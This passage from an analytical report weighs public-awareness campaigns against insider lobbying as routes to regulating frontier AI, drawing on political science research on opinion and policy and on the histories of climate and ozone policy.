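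People cared most about safety. They chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation (about 56% against 44%). This gap understates the preference, because in about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same aim, so aim could not affect the choice. Where the aims differed, people must have picked safety about 60% of the time (0.57 × 60.5% + 0.43 × 50% ≈ 56%). The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but by too little to rule out chance.

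Lundgren and Tallberg counted people as elite if they had high education, high income and a managerial or professional job. Like other respondents, these elites preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly. They more strongly preferred that governments, rather than technology firms, make the rules, and did not differ significantly from others on whether the rules should be national or international. Across the whole sample, support for regulating AI rose with education and income.

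The comparison between elites and the public, which the researchers call exploratory, gives only limited support to either a public or an insider strategy. A campaigner for a public strategy can argue that citizens would push harder for safety than elites would. An insider can reply that well-off professionals want regulation at least as much as the public does, and trust companies less to write it. But this definition of elites includes dentists and bank managers, who have no more say over frontier AI than most voters. A survey of professionals also can't capture how rivals and investors affect the decisions of ministers, generals and AI executives.

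The study found a wider gap between citizens and governments than between richer and poorer citizens. American policy has favoured innovation, company self-regulation and national freedom of action. Lundgren and Tallberg judge it the worst match for what respondents chose, including American respondents.

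## Whether public opinion moves policy, and how fast

A government may ignore what citizens want on AI because they have not pressed it hard enough, or because public pressure makes no difference. A famous American study supports the second explanation, but several political scientists who re-analysed its data doubt that the data can support it. If the study is right, campaigners who spend their money on persuading voters are wasting most of it.

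### Average citizens, the affluent and interest groups

In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) analysed 1,779 proposed policy changes from national surveys of Americans conducted between 1981 and 2002. They checked whether the government adopted each proposal within four years of the survey. They also estimated support for each one among people in the middle of the income distribution (average citizens) and at the 90th percentile (the affluent), and recorded where 43 prominent interest groups stood.

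To separate the three influences, they fitted an equation of this form:

**adoption = constant + a × average citizens' support + b × affluent support + c × interest groups' support**

Gilens and Page estimated how strongly a policy's adoption depends on the views of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups. When they tested each group separately, all three seemed to matter, with coefficients of 0.64 for average citizens, 0.81 for the affluent and 0.59 for interest groups. When they put all three in the same equation, which holds the other two groups' views constant, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, while the others fell only to 0.76 and 0.56. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence, and get the policies they want only when richer people want them too.

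Bashir (2015) points out that journalists, not Gilens and Page, called the United States an oligarchy. He adds that Gilens and Page's full equation explains less than a tenth of the variation in whether proposals succeeded, so even the affluent can hardly be said to dominate.

The affluent people in this study are also not the elites who matter to an insider strategy. A family at the 90th percentile of income earned just over $155,000 in 2022, about as much as two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, according to *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026). The study therefore can't show how much influence a billionaire, an AI executive or a general has.

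### When the groups want the same thing

Suppose Congress considers ten bills. Average citizens and the affluent agree about nine of them, and only the affluent want the tenth. A Congress that follows the affluent will do what they want on all ten bills and what average citizens want on nine. A Congress that follows average citizens will do the reverse. Only the tenth bill distinguishes the two, so if it fails because a committee ran out of time, a Congress that follows the affluent will look as if it follows average citizens.

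The real data are much like this. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of the middle and the affluent were on the same side of 89.6% of the 1,779 proposals. That leaves 185 disagreements:

| Who favoured the change | Proposals | Adopted | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the affluent | 107 | 40 | 67 |
| Only the middle | 78 | 20 | 58 |

The affluent got their way 98 times (40 changes adopted and 58 blocked) and the middle 87 times (20 adopted and 67 blocked), or 53% against 47%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The government adopted 37% of the changes that only the affluent favoured and 26% of those that only the middle favoured. Both groups were more likely to succeed when blocking a change than when seeking one. Branham and colleagues conclude that the affluent have somewhat more influence than they should, which could add up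 over decades, but that they don't dominate.

This count treats 51% support and 90% support alike, whereas Gilens and Page used the full range. Bashir challenged their equation by testing it on simulated data in which average citizens had a good deal of influence, and it often produced estimates near zero. Gilens replied that Bashir had discarded about 95% of his simulated datasets and that the rest were unrepresentative. When Gilens reran the simulation without that step and without another that had weakened the intended effects, the misleading result appeared in fewer than 1% of trials. The simulation is therefore a weak objection to the equation, but the count of wins and losses doesn't depend on the simulation.

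Enns argues in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that even where the middle class and the affluent differ in their support, policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens replies in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”* that citizens who get what they want because richer people happen to agree with them have no protection if the richer people change their minds.

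Gilens had earlier tried to get round the overlap by keeping only proposals on which support among the poor and the affluent differed by more than 10 percentage points. Adoption then seemed to have nothing to do with what the poor wanted. Enns's 2026 article argues that this step created Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each of two sets of data disappears when a researcher combines them. An invented example shows how:

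| Poorer citizens in favour | Chance of passing: bills the affluent like more | Chance of passing: bills the poor like more | Chance of passing: all bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | none at this level | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 80% | none at this level | 40% | 40% |

In both sets of bills, 30 points more support among the poor raises the chance of passing by 10 points. But bills that the affluent like more pass more often at any given level of support among the poor, and they tend to have less support among the poor. In the last column, this difference between the sets cancels out the effect of poor people's support, so the poor appear to have no influence. When Enns allowed for the difference in the real data, the coefficient for the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and the one for the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31.

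That does not prove that politicians listen to both groups equally. In Enns's own simulations, the corrected method showed both groups having influence even when he had built the data so that only one did. The groups' views are too similar for anyone to tell from these surveys whom politicians follow.

In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asks Enns whether much has really changed, since bills that the affluent like more still pass more often. Enns doubts that this counts as an advantage. In 1986, for example, 17% of the affluent and 6% of the poor supported a proposal to cut Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. If such a cut were more likely to pass, most of the affluent would be getting something they opposed. He and Gelman agree that the very rich probably have far more influence than either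 group, and that these data cannot measure that influence.

For AI, comparing the public as a whole with business is more useful, because their views differ enough to estimate their influence separately. Enns found coefficients of 3.11 for public support, 2.37 for business groups' support and 1.11 for mass-membership groups' support. The difference between the public and business coefficients is not statistically significant, and Enns cautions that nobody can know whether this is the right model. His result is still more encouraging for a strategy of raising public awareness than the 2014 result, but it gives no reason to expect voters to routinely prevail over industry.

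Policy also depends on which voters politicians listen to. *The Party or the Purse?* (Lax, Phillips and Zelizer, 2019) examined 49 Senate votes from 2001 to 2015 and found that earlier research had overstated the influence of the affluent and neglected the influence of party. If senators attend mainly to their own party's voters, a campaign that wins over 60% of the country but few Republicans may not change any Republican senator's vote.

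### Quiet and noisy politics

Paul Burstein's 2003 review, *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, covered 30 studies. Public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases where researchers had measured its effect, and the effect was substantial in at least a third. The effect was stronger on more salient issues, and it remained when researchers accounted for interest groups and elites.

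Burstein warned that these cases are not typical, because researchers need polls and pollsters ask about subjects already in the news. The proposals Gilens collected have the same bias. Public opinion probably counts for much less on the thousands of minor rules that pollsters have never asked about.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted, whichever party was in government. Few voters followed the subject, so politicians had little to gain by mastering it and relied on the managers' expertise. Informal committees, where business was well represented, did much of the drafting. Executive pay involved the same companies but angered voters, and managers found it much harder to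 keep politicians out of that issue.

American accounting rules went from getting little public attention to getting a lot within two years. In 2000 the chief financial regulator tried to stop audit firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audited. The firms lobbied hard, and he settled for a much weaker rule. Then the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, and the telephone company WorldCom admitted a multibillion-dollar fraud in June 2002. Five weeks later President Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which the Senate had passed by 99 votes to 0. The act banned most of those consulting services and created a new body to oversee auditors.

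Many proposals for frontier AI, such as a test that a model must pass before release, are closer to takeover rules than to executive pay. Culpepper's account suggests that AI companies will write such rules unless voters are watching. It also suggests why campaigners can't rely on anger alone. The reformers of 2002 had their proposals ready when the scandals broke, so voters who were furious about WorldCom did not have to decide which services auditors could sell.

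### Attention fades and demand falls

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs divided public attention to a problem into five stages:

1. The problem exists, and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that the problem can be solved.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
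4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, bored or frightened of thinking about it.
5. Another problem takes over, and this one gets only occasional attention.

Downs did not think the attention was wasted, because programmes and agencies created during the second stage often survive into the fifth and keep working. A campaign might therefore do better using a brief peak in attention to set up a well-funded regulator than trying to keep the public alarmed for ten years.

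But a law can also weaken once the public stops paying attention. Sarbanes–Oxley required outside auditors to check companies' internal financial controls. Regulators repeatedly postponed the requirement for smaller companies, and few voters noticed when Congress permanently exempted them in 2010.

Success can reduce pressure as well. Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in 1995, using American surveys on defence and social spending. The surveys asked whether the government should spend more or less, so the answers depended on what it was already spending:

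**demand for more = level the public wants − level it already has**

If people want the government to spend 100 and it spends 60, the gap is 40. If it then raises spending to 90, the gap falls to 10, though people still want 100. Wlezien found that support for more spending did tend to fall after budgets rose and recover after they were cut.

A weak AI law could likewise reduce demand for further regulation if voters thought it had dealt with the problem. Some people believe that only a halt would prevent extinction, and on their view a modest testing law might leave too little public pressure to achieve one. The comparison with spending is imperfect, because voters can more easily learn that a budget has doubled than judge whether a safety test works. The effect also works in reverse, so a government that abolished safety rules might revive demand for them.

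### Where public opinion comes from

Citizens get many of their opinions from politicians, though these studies treat opinion as something politicians respond to. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains how this happens. People first have to receive a message, which is more likely if they follow politics. They then tend to accept it if it comes from their own side and resist it if it comes from the other, using signals called elite cues to tell which side it belongs to. When a pollster calls, they answer from whatever considerations come to mind.

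Zaller's best evidence is American opinion on the Vietnam War. In the early years, when leaders of both parties and most of the press supported the war, the liberals and conservatives who followed politics most closely were the most supportive. After the leaders split, well-informed liberals turned against the war while well-informed conservatives kept supporting it, and people who paid little attention changed their views much less. If citizens had simply been reacting to events in Vietnam, the best-informed would not have split so closely along the same lines as their leaders. Opinion on global warming later split in a similar way.

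In a more recent experiment, David Broockman and Daniel Butler worked with American state legislators who sent some of their constituents letters explaining where the legislators stood on various issues. Constituents who got a letter often adopted the legislator's position, even when the letter contained hardly any argument for it.

If politicians can lead opinion this easily, opinion and policy sometimes agree because politicians have persuaded the public to support what they already planned to do. Burstein's three-quarters would then overstate how often public opinion drives policy. Insider strategies could also support public ones, since convincing a few trusted senators may be the easiest way to convince their voters.

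Zaller counts journalists, experts and some activists among his elites, so campaigners can give cues too. His theory works best for subjects that people know only from the news. A parent whose daughter spends every evening with a chatbot can form an opinion from what she sees at home, but people have no such direct experience of superintelligence. The public is therefore likely to rely heavily on prominent people for its views on extinction risk, and could divide quickly if those people disagree.

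### How long each route takes

In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (1983), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro identified 357 significant changes in American opinion on particular issues between 1935 and 1979, then checked how policy had changed by a year after each one. Policy had moved in the same direction as opinion in 43% of cases, in the opposite direction in 22%, and not at all in a third. It most often moved in the same direction when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient.

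Government spending can follow public opinion fairly fast because legislatures pass a budget every year, and later work by Stuart Soroka and Wlezien found that spending tends to adjust in the next budget. Other policies take longer. Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw studied eight decades of policy in the American states and found that the response to public opinion was small each year but added up to large changes over many years. Even broad public support doesn't guarantee a change in policy. Bashir reports that when at least 80% of average citizens wanted a change, it happened within four years only 47% of the time.

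Lobbying is not reliably quicker. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues on which lobbyists were active in Washington. After four years, policy had not changed on about 60% of them. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research that credits nearly 300 American interest groups with a policy change since 1945, but a list of successes doesn't show how many groups failed or how long the successful ones took.

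Researchers have rarely timed the two routes on the same issue, so any comparison between them is rough. Part of the delay is common to both:

**time to a law = time to win over the audience + time to pass the law + time to put it into effect**

Suppose, for illustration, that persuading the public takes four years, persuading key legislators takes one, and passing and applying a law takes three. The public route then takes seven years and the insider route four, so persuading legislators four times as fast only cuts the total time by a little under half. Widespread public concern may also speed up passing and applying the law, as it did for Sarbanes–Oxley, while a bill that gets little public attention can wait for years because no politician suffers from the delay.

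Insiders have a much clearer advantage when the decision needs no new law. Within weeks, an official can change how a testing body works, and a company can postpone a model, as Anthropic did. The Brazilian mayors could send the tax letters themselves, and the effect was visible within two years.

Someone who expects dangerous AI in three years should therefore put little hope in slowly persuading the public, unless opinion has already changed or a shock is likely to speed up the change. If dangerous AI is fifteen years away, the extra time needed to persuade the public matters much less than whether the resulting law survives the next government.

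### China and private companies

Almost all of this evidence comes from democracies, and most of it from the United States. Authoritarian governments also take public opinion into account, as Enns notes, but for different reasons. Chinese leaders, for example, risk unrest rather than electoral defeat.

For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu sent online requests for help with welfare payments to more than 2,000 Chinese county governments. About a third replied to an ordinary request. The share was roughly eight to ten percentage points higher when the writer threatened to organise others or to complain to higher officials. The central government can also move quickly. Protests against Covid lockdowns spread through several cities in late November 2022, and the government dropped most of the restrictions in early December. The virus was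 already escaping control and the economy was suffering, which may also have influenced the decision.

Welfare payments and lockdowns can cause grievances that people feel directly. Neither case suggests that Chinese citizens could press their government to slow frontier AI, especially since censors can suppress a campaign before it grows. Foreign campaigners have even less access to the Chinese public and are more likely to have influence through Chinese scientists and officials. A treaty that needs China's consent therefore probably depends more on insiders than an American law does.

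Companies answer to voters only through the laws that voters might demand, but they also depend on customers, staff and investors. Brayden King studied boycotts of American companies from 1990 to 2005 and found that targets were more likely to give way when the boycott got a lot of media coverage and when the company's reputation was already declining. This finding applies best to companies whose customers can easily leave. A public boycott is less of a threat to an AI company that earns much of its money from other businesses and from governments.

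A company can also use concessions to avoid a law. In experiments by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019), modest voluntary environmental measures by companies reduced support for stricter government regulation. An AI laboratory may announce a short pause out of genuine concern, but the announcement could still reduce voters' support for making the next pause compulsory.

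## Global warming: what mass engagement achieved and what it cost

Global warming is the longest-running test of a public-awareness strategy against a slow, technical, worldwide danger. Scientists told governments about it decades before most voters had heard of it, and campaigners then spent thirty years publicizing it. AI campaigners have adopted some of their methods, though Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that they must avoid the partisan divide over climate "at all costs".

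### Scientists, governments and then the public

In 1965, President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers described the warming effect of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. In 1979, a National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Officials read these reports and paid for more research, but did little to cut emissions.

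On 23 June 1988, during a severe drought, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% confident that the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. His testimony made front pages. Later that year the United Nations' environment and weather agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its scientists assess the research, and its member governments approve the summaries line by line.

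At first, elites responded quickly. Well-informed governments agreed that the problem was real, but they did not agree to pay for solving it. In 1992 most of the world's governments signed a treaty to prevent dangerous warming, which the US Senate ratified within months, but it set no binding limits on emissions. In 1997, as negotiators prepared such limits for the Kyoto Protocol, the Senate voted 95–0 against any deal that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy.

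The largest public campaigns came later, with Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in 2006 and the school strikes of 2019. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now about two-thirds higher than in 1990. Emissions would probably have risen more without the campaigns, but nobody can say how much more.

### Almost everyone knows, and few put it first

Awareness spread quickly. In a 2007 review of twenty years of American polls, Matthew Nisbet and Teresa Myers found that 39% of people had heard of the greenhouse effect in 1986, 58% in September 1988 and 74% in 1990. By 2006, 91% had heard of global warming.

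Worry rose less steadily. The share of Americans who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007, then fell to 28% in 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource. It reached a low of 25% in 2011. In March 2026 it was 44%, which Gallup describes as among the highest since 1989.

Even fewer people treat climate change as a top issue, and the share seems to be falling. When Research!America asked people to choose the country's three most serious issues, 26.4% included climate change in 2024 and only 14.5% did in 2026. The list of options seems to have changed between the surveys, which may explain part of the drop. But Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) also describes climate as a background issue this election year, behind prices, the Middle East and AI.

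An issue that few voters put first can still affect an election. UC Santa Barbara's *US voters' climate change opinions swing elections* describes a study that simulated the 2020 presidential election with the effect of climate opinion removed. In the simulation, Republicans gained at least three percentage points of the popular vote, probably enough to win. This estimate is less certain than it sounds because it is hard to separate people's views on climate from everything else that made them Democrats.

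Democrats and Republicans now disagree about almost every aspect of climate change. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 68% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans think it is doing a great deal or quite a bit of harm to people in the United States, and that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans think the federal government is doing too little. A separate Pew Research Center (2026) survey found that 63% of Democrats call climate change a very big national problem, while Republicans rank it among the smallest. The Miami Herald (2026) reports that 6% of Republicans worry about it a great deal.

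### The cap-and-trade bill

The United States came close to passing a comprehensive climate law in 2009. Under the proposed cap-and-trade system, the government would issue a limited number of permits to emit carbon and reduce the number over time. Companies that could cut emissions cheaply could sell their spare permits to companies that could not. Congress had used the same method against acid rain in 1990, with support from both parties.

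*Naming the Problem* (Skocpol, 2013) gives a detailed history of the attempt. The main sponsor was the US Climate Action Partnership, a coalition of company heads and large environmental groups that went public in 2007. Its leaders negotiated a blueprint among themselves and took it to Congress in January 2009. They had reason for confidence because the new president, Barack Obama, supported cap and trade, as had John McCain, the Republican he defeated.

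In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed the bill by 219 votes to 212. That summer, supporters of the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, confronted Democrats about the bill and Obama's health reform at public meetings. One compromise after another failed in the Senate, where 60 of the 100 members had to agree before a bill could reach a vote. The Democratic leader gave up in July 2010, with no Republican senator willing to support any version.

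Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, blames the failure of cap-and-trade legislation on a strategy that relied on insiders. Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) describes a plan in which business leaders would deliver Republican votes to replace those of Democrats from coal and oil states. But in WGBH's *Will the Grass Be Greener in Obama's Second Term* (2013), Skocpol says the Republican Party planned as early as 2006 to discourage its politicians from any such compromise. The coalition behind the legislation was therefore bargaining with business leaders who could no longer deliver the votes.

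The campaign for the climate bill also had few organised supporters outside Washington. Its public effort was largely advertising, and consultants advised it to talk about green jobs or foreign oil rather than global warming. Health reformers, by contrast, had built a network of groups in states and districts after their defeat in 1994, and these groups could press wavering Democrats. Obama signed the health law in March 2010, while the climate bill was failing.

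### Would a movement have saved it?

The comparison with health reform is weaker than it first looks, because Democrats could pass that law without any Republicans. On climate, 44 House Democrats voted no and only eight Republicans voted yes. At the end of 2009 the Senate had 60 Democrats and allied independents and 40 Republicans. If senators had divided in the same proportions as House members, the bill would have had:

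**60 × (211 ÷ 255) + 40 × (8 ÷ 176) ≈ 50 + 2 = 52 votes**

That is a majority of the Senate, but eight short of the 60 votes required. The Senate's rules could therefore explain the failure even if the campaigners made no mistakes. Skocpol accepts that the 60-vote requirement and the regional split among Democrats made defeat unsurprising, but she thinks organised citizens could have changed what was possible.

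Some of the missing votes might have come from coal-state Democrats, but most had to come from Republicans, who feared their party's primary voters. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his 2010 primary runoff by 71% to 29%, though he had also angered conservatives by voting for the bank bailout. Skocpol herself argues that opponents drew their power from leverage within the Republican Party rather than from general popularity. A larger movement of people who never vote in Republican primaries would have struggled to reduce that leverage. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* agrees that the party's radicalisation was the underlying problem, but adds that very few people foresaw it.

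Environmentalists in Washington often blame the recession for the failure of the carbon cap. Skocpol replies that health reform passed in the same recession, although it offered families something they might need if they lost their jobs, while a carbon cap threatened to raise their energy bills. Studies disagree about whether economic hardship weakens public belief in climate change. NCEL describes Yale research on 1,043 people that found no link between local economic decline and belief in climate change. People's views shifted with the environmental voting records of their members of Congress. But *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions* (2017) found that exposure to economic risk made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to deny that humans were changing the climate.

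Others blame the climate bill's failure on Obama's decision to put health reform first. Skocpol notes that health reformers won even though they complained about his weak leadership in almost the same words as the environmentalists. When climate advocates asked the White House for more help, his chief of staff told them "to get me some Republicans".

The opponents had more money. OpenSecrets, which tracks political spending, counted $175 million in lobbying by the oil and gas industry in 2009 and $22.4 million by environmental groups. Not all of this lobbying concerned the climate bill, and some companies lobbied for it. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated in 2019 that lobbying by both sides combined had reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. If that is roughly right, lobbying mattered, but the bill would have had a nearly even chance of failing without it.

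Together, these explanations make it doubtful that a movement could have won in 2010. Skocpol's argument is more persuasive about what happened afterwards. The failed bargain left supporters with no national organisation to continue the fight, but it had helped their opponents build one.

### What makes people worry

Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, tried to explain why Americans' concern rose and fell between 2002 and 2010. They combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index. Ohio State University's *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012) says the surveys covered 84,086 people and that the index roughly matches the percentage who saw climate change as a serious threat. The index stayed between 41 and 45 until 2005, climbed to about 53 in 2007 and fell below 45 by the end of 2008.

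The researchers then fitted an equation of this kind:

**concern = constant + a × elite cues + b × economy + c × media coverage + d × advocacy + e × science + f × weather**

Elite cues, measured through congressional votes, hearings and press releases, had the largest effect on public concern, followed by the economy. Concern was highest when Republicans in Congress voted against environmental measures less often and some wrote climate bills with Democrats. It fell as the parties moved apart. Media coverage also mattered, but it mostly reflected what politicians were doing. Extreme weather and new articles in scientific journals had no effect, while major reports and popular science magazines had a small one.

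Most advocacy also had little effect. Gore's film was an exception that raised concern strongly but briefly, according to *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle and Jenkins, 2012). In Solving for Pattern's interview *Robert Brulle* (2013), Brulle attributes this to the coverage the film attracted rather than the number of people who went to see it.

The equation explained nearly 80% of the variation in concern, but the researchers had only 36 quarters of data and about 18 measures to choose from, so some would fit well by luck. In a note, they also say that when they added the previous quarter's concern, none of the other factors remained statistically significant. They left it out because including it can hide real effects when the other factors follow trends of their own. That choice is defensible, but the results depend on it. Politicians may also have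 been following the public, in which case the equation overstates how much they led it.

*Elite cues, media coverage, and public concern* (Carmichael and Brulle, 2017) extended the period to 2001–2013 and used a method that traces indirect effects, such as politicians influencing news coverage, which then influences voters. Elite cues, advocacy and the economy still mattered. Scientific information still had no effect, but weather now had one. The two studies share two authors and most of the same years, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

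For campaigners, the size of the change in the index matters as much as its cause. A hit film, two years of cooperation between the parties and a growing economy together raised the index by about ten points, and the gain disappeared within about a year.

### Who divided the parties

Before the Kyoto Protocol, Republicans and Democrats held similar views on global warming. The gap between the shares of each party who worried a great deal about it grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 in 2017, according to Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*. A common explanation, which Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway popularised in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), is that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks spent decades spreading doubts about the science, and journalists repeated those doubts for the sake of balance.

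*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) argues that Republicans were mainly reacting against Democrats. The authors' earlier study of news coverage from 1984 to 2014 found that people who denied the science never appeared in more than a quarter of articles on climate change. Stories stressing scientific uncertainty fell from about 45% in 1997 to about 10% in 2014. Democratic politicians sometimes featured in over half of climate stories, and at least 90% of their messages supported climate science or action. Under George W. Bush, fewer than 20% of Republican messages cast doubt on the science.

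Using 172 poll questions, Merkley and Stecula found that scepticism among Republicans tended to rise after coverage of Democrats increased. In their experiment, Republicans who saw Democratic politicians endorse climate science became more sceptical of it. On this account, Gore was a very poor messenger. When his film came out, 75% of Republicans disliked him, and in 2007 he featured in more than half of Fox News stories about climate change.

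This can be consistent with Brulle's findings, because the film could have both raised average concern and divided the country. For example, a country might have equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, with 40% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans worried. If a film raises concern to 65% among Democrats and lowers it to 25% among Republicans, average concern rises from 35% to 45%, but the gap between the parties grows from 10 points to 40.

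Merkley and Stecula's evidence does not show that the organised opposition had no effect, because companies and think tanks could have influenced Republican politicians without appearing in the news, as Merkley and Stecula acknowledge. Counting politicians' statements also leaves out their actions. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) describes the Bush administration as widely viewed as the most anti-environmental in American history, partly because it denied the significance of human-caused warming. Democrats also speak most about climate when a bill is pending, which is when its opponents campaign hardest, so the order of events can't show which side influenced Republican voters.

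The results of experiments on party cues also vary. Skytte, in *The Effect of Real-News Party Cues*, showed 12,177 Americans real news articles with and without party cues and found mostly modest effects, though these effects could still add up over twenty years of coverage. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news were more sceptical of climate change but no more sceptical of evolution, which suggests they learned their doubt about climate change from politics.

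The Green New Deal shows how quickly voters can divide along party lines. In December 2018, researchers at Yale described this plan for clean energy and guaranteed jobs to American voters without saying that Democrats had proposed it. Most of the voters had never heard of the plan, and 57% of conservative Republicans supported it. By April 2019, after months of publicity and attacks on Fox News, only 32% did. Publicity and organised opposition both contributed to the fall, since opponents needed a well-known plan to attack.

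In Britain, mass publicity about climate change did not divide the parties at first. From 2005 Friends of the Earth ran a mass campaign for a law with binding emissions targets, and David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, supported one. In 2008 the House of Commons passed the Climate Change Act by 463 votes to 3. A public campaign therefore doesn't have to divide the parties if leaders on both sides endorse its demand early. But the agreement did not last, and in October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, by then the Conservative leader, promised to repeal the Act.

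### The school strikes and the Sunrise Movement

Greta Thunberg began her school strike outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018. Organisers estimated that several million people around the world joined strikes in September 2019. Economists later used mobile phone data to measure travel to the strikes in Germany. The Green Party gained more votes in places with higher participation, apparently in part because children persuaded their parents.

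Votes for Green parties have had large effects. Germany's Greens, who grew out of the environmental and anti-nuclear movements, entered the national government in 1998. In 2000 that government guaranteed high prices for solar and wind power for twenty years. This created a market for solar panels long before they were competitive, and Chinese manufacturers then made them cheap for everyone. This may be the most valuable achievement of mass environmental politics. The same movement opposed nuclear power, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 while still burning coal.

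In the United States, the Sunrise Movement, a group of young climate activists, occupied the office of the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi in November 2018 to demand a Green New Deal. Joe Biden began his 2020 presidential campaign with a $1.7 trillion climate plan over ten years. After he won the nomination, his team negotiated with supporters of Bernie Sanders, including Sunrise's co-founder Varshini Prakash, and his plan grew to $2 trillion over four years. The movement was probably one reason climate was near the top of the Democrats' agenda when they won control of Congress.

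Insiders decided which climate bill Congress passed. In 2021 the House approved about $555 billion for climate and clean energy, but the Senate was evenly divided, so the bill needed every Democrat's vote, and Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, refused to support it. He and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, then negotiated a new bill in secret, and most senators did not know about it until the two men announced it in July 2022. The resulting Inflation Reduction Act provided about $370 billion, two-thirds of the House's figure, and required the government to keep offering land and sea areas for oil and gas drilling. It passed the Senate 51 to 50, with every Republican opposed and the vice president breaking the tie.

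The Act also avoided both obstacles that had defeated cap and trade. It paid companies and households to use clean energy instead of raising the price of carbon, so voters saw benefits rather than costs. Democrats also passed it under budget rules that require only a simple majority. Even the 2009 bill might have passed under those rules, given the earlier estimate that it had 52 votes. Activists influenced how much Democrats asked for, but no one has documented any influence on Manchin. Without their pressure, though, the proposal he cut down would probably have been smaller to begin with.

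Modelling groups expected the Act to reduce American emissions to about 40% below their 2005 level by 2030, compared with about 30% without it.

### What survives in late 2026

Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2024 and dismantled much of the Inflation Reduction Act within a year. Under a law that President Trump signed in July 2025, the tax credit for electric cars ended that September and the one for home solar panels ended that December. Wind and solar farms that did not start construction by July 2026 can claim their credits only if they are operating by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy, batteries and carbon capture remain available into the 2030s, with limits on Chinese involvement. Projects that started in time will still get built.

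The insiders had planned for such an attack, expecting Republicans to defend factories and jobs in their own districts, which received most of the investment. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans asked their leaders to protect the credits, but nearly all of them voted for the final law. Mass concern didn't save the Act either, since the people who worried most about climate already voted for Democrats.

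Even the oldest achievement of elite awareness proved reversible. The Trump administration has withdrawn the United States from the IPCC and stopped measuring carbon dioxide at the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, according to Change Research's *Americans Feel Climate Events, Split on Federal Action* (2026).

### The ozone treaty

Governments dealt much faster with another threat to the atmosphere. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer that protects life from ultraviolet light. American consumers turned away from aerosols within a few years, some manufacturers dropped CFCs voluntarily, and in 1978 the US government banned most uses of them in spray cans. No mass movement organised this response, and consumers could act on the warning by switching to products such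 as roll-on deodorant.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, diplomats from 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Later amendments required a complete phase-out. The US Senate ratified the treaty by 83 votes to 0 in March 1988, three months before Hansen's testimony.

Ozone depletion was a far easier problem to solve than global warming. Five companies made nearly all American CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and it could hope to sell the replacements. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3.5 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided skin cancer. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supplied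 most of the world's energy, and the countries that burned them would bear the costs of cutting back while everyone shared the benefits.

CFC substitutes still had to be developed, however. DuPont had stopped most of its research on them around 1981 and resumed it in 1986, when international limits looked likely. Frontier AI, like CFCs, has only a few producers, but they have no safer product that would give customers and governments the same advantages. A credible threat of regulation might encourage them to look for one, as it did with DuPont.

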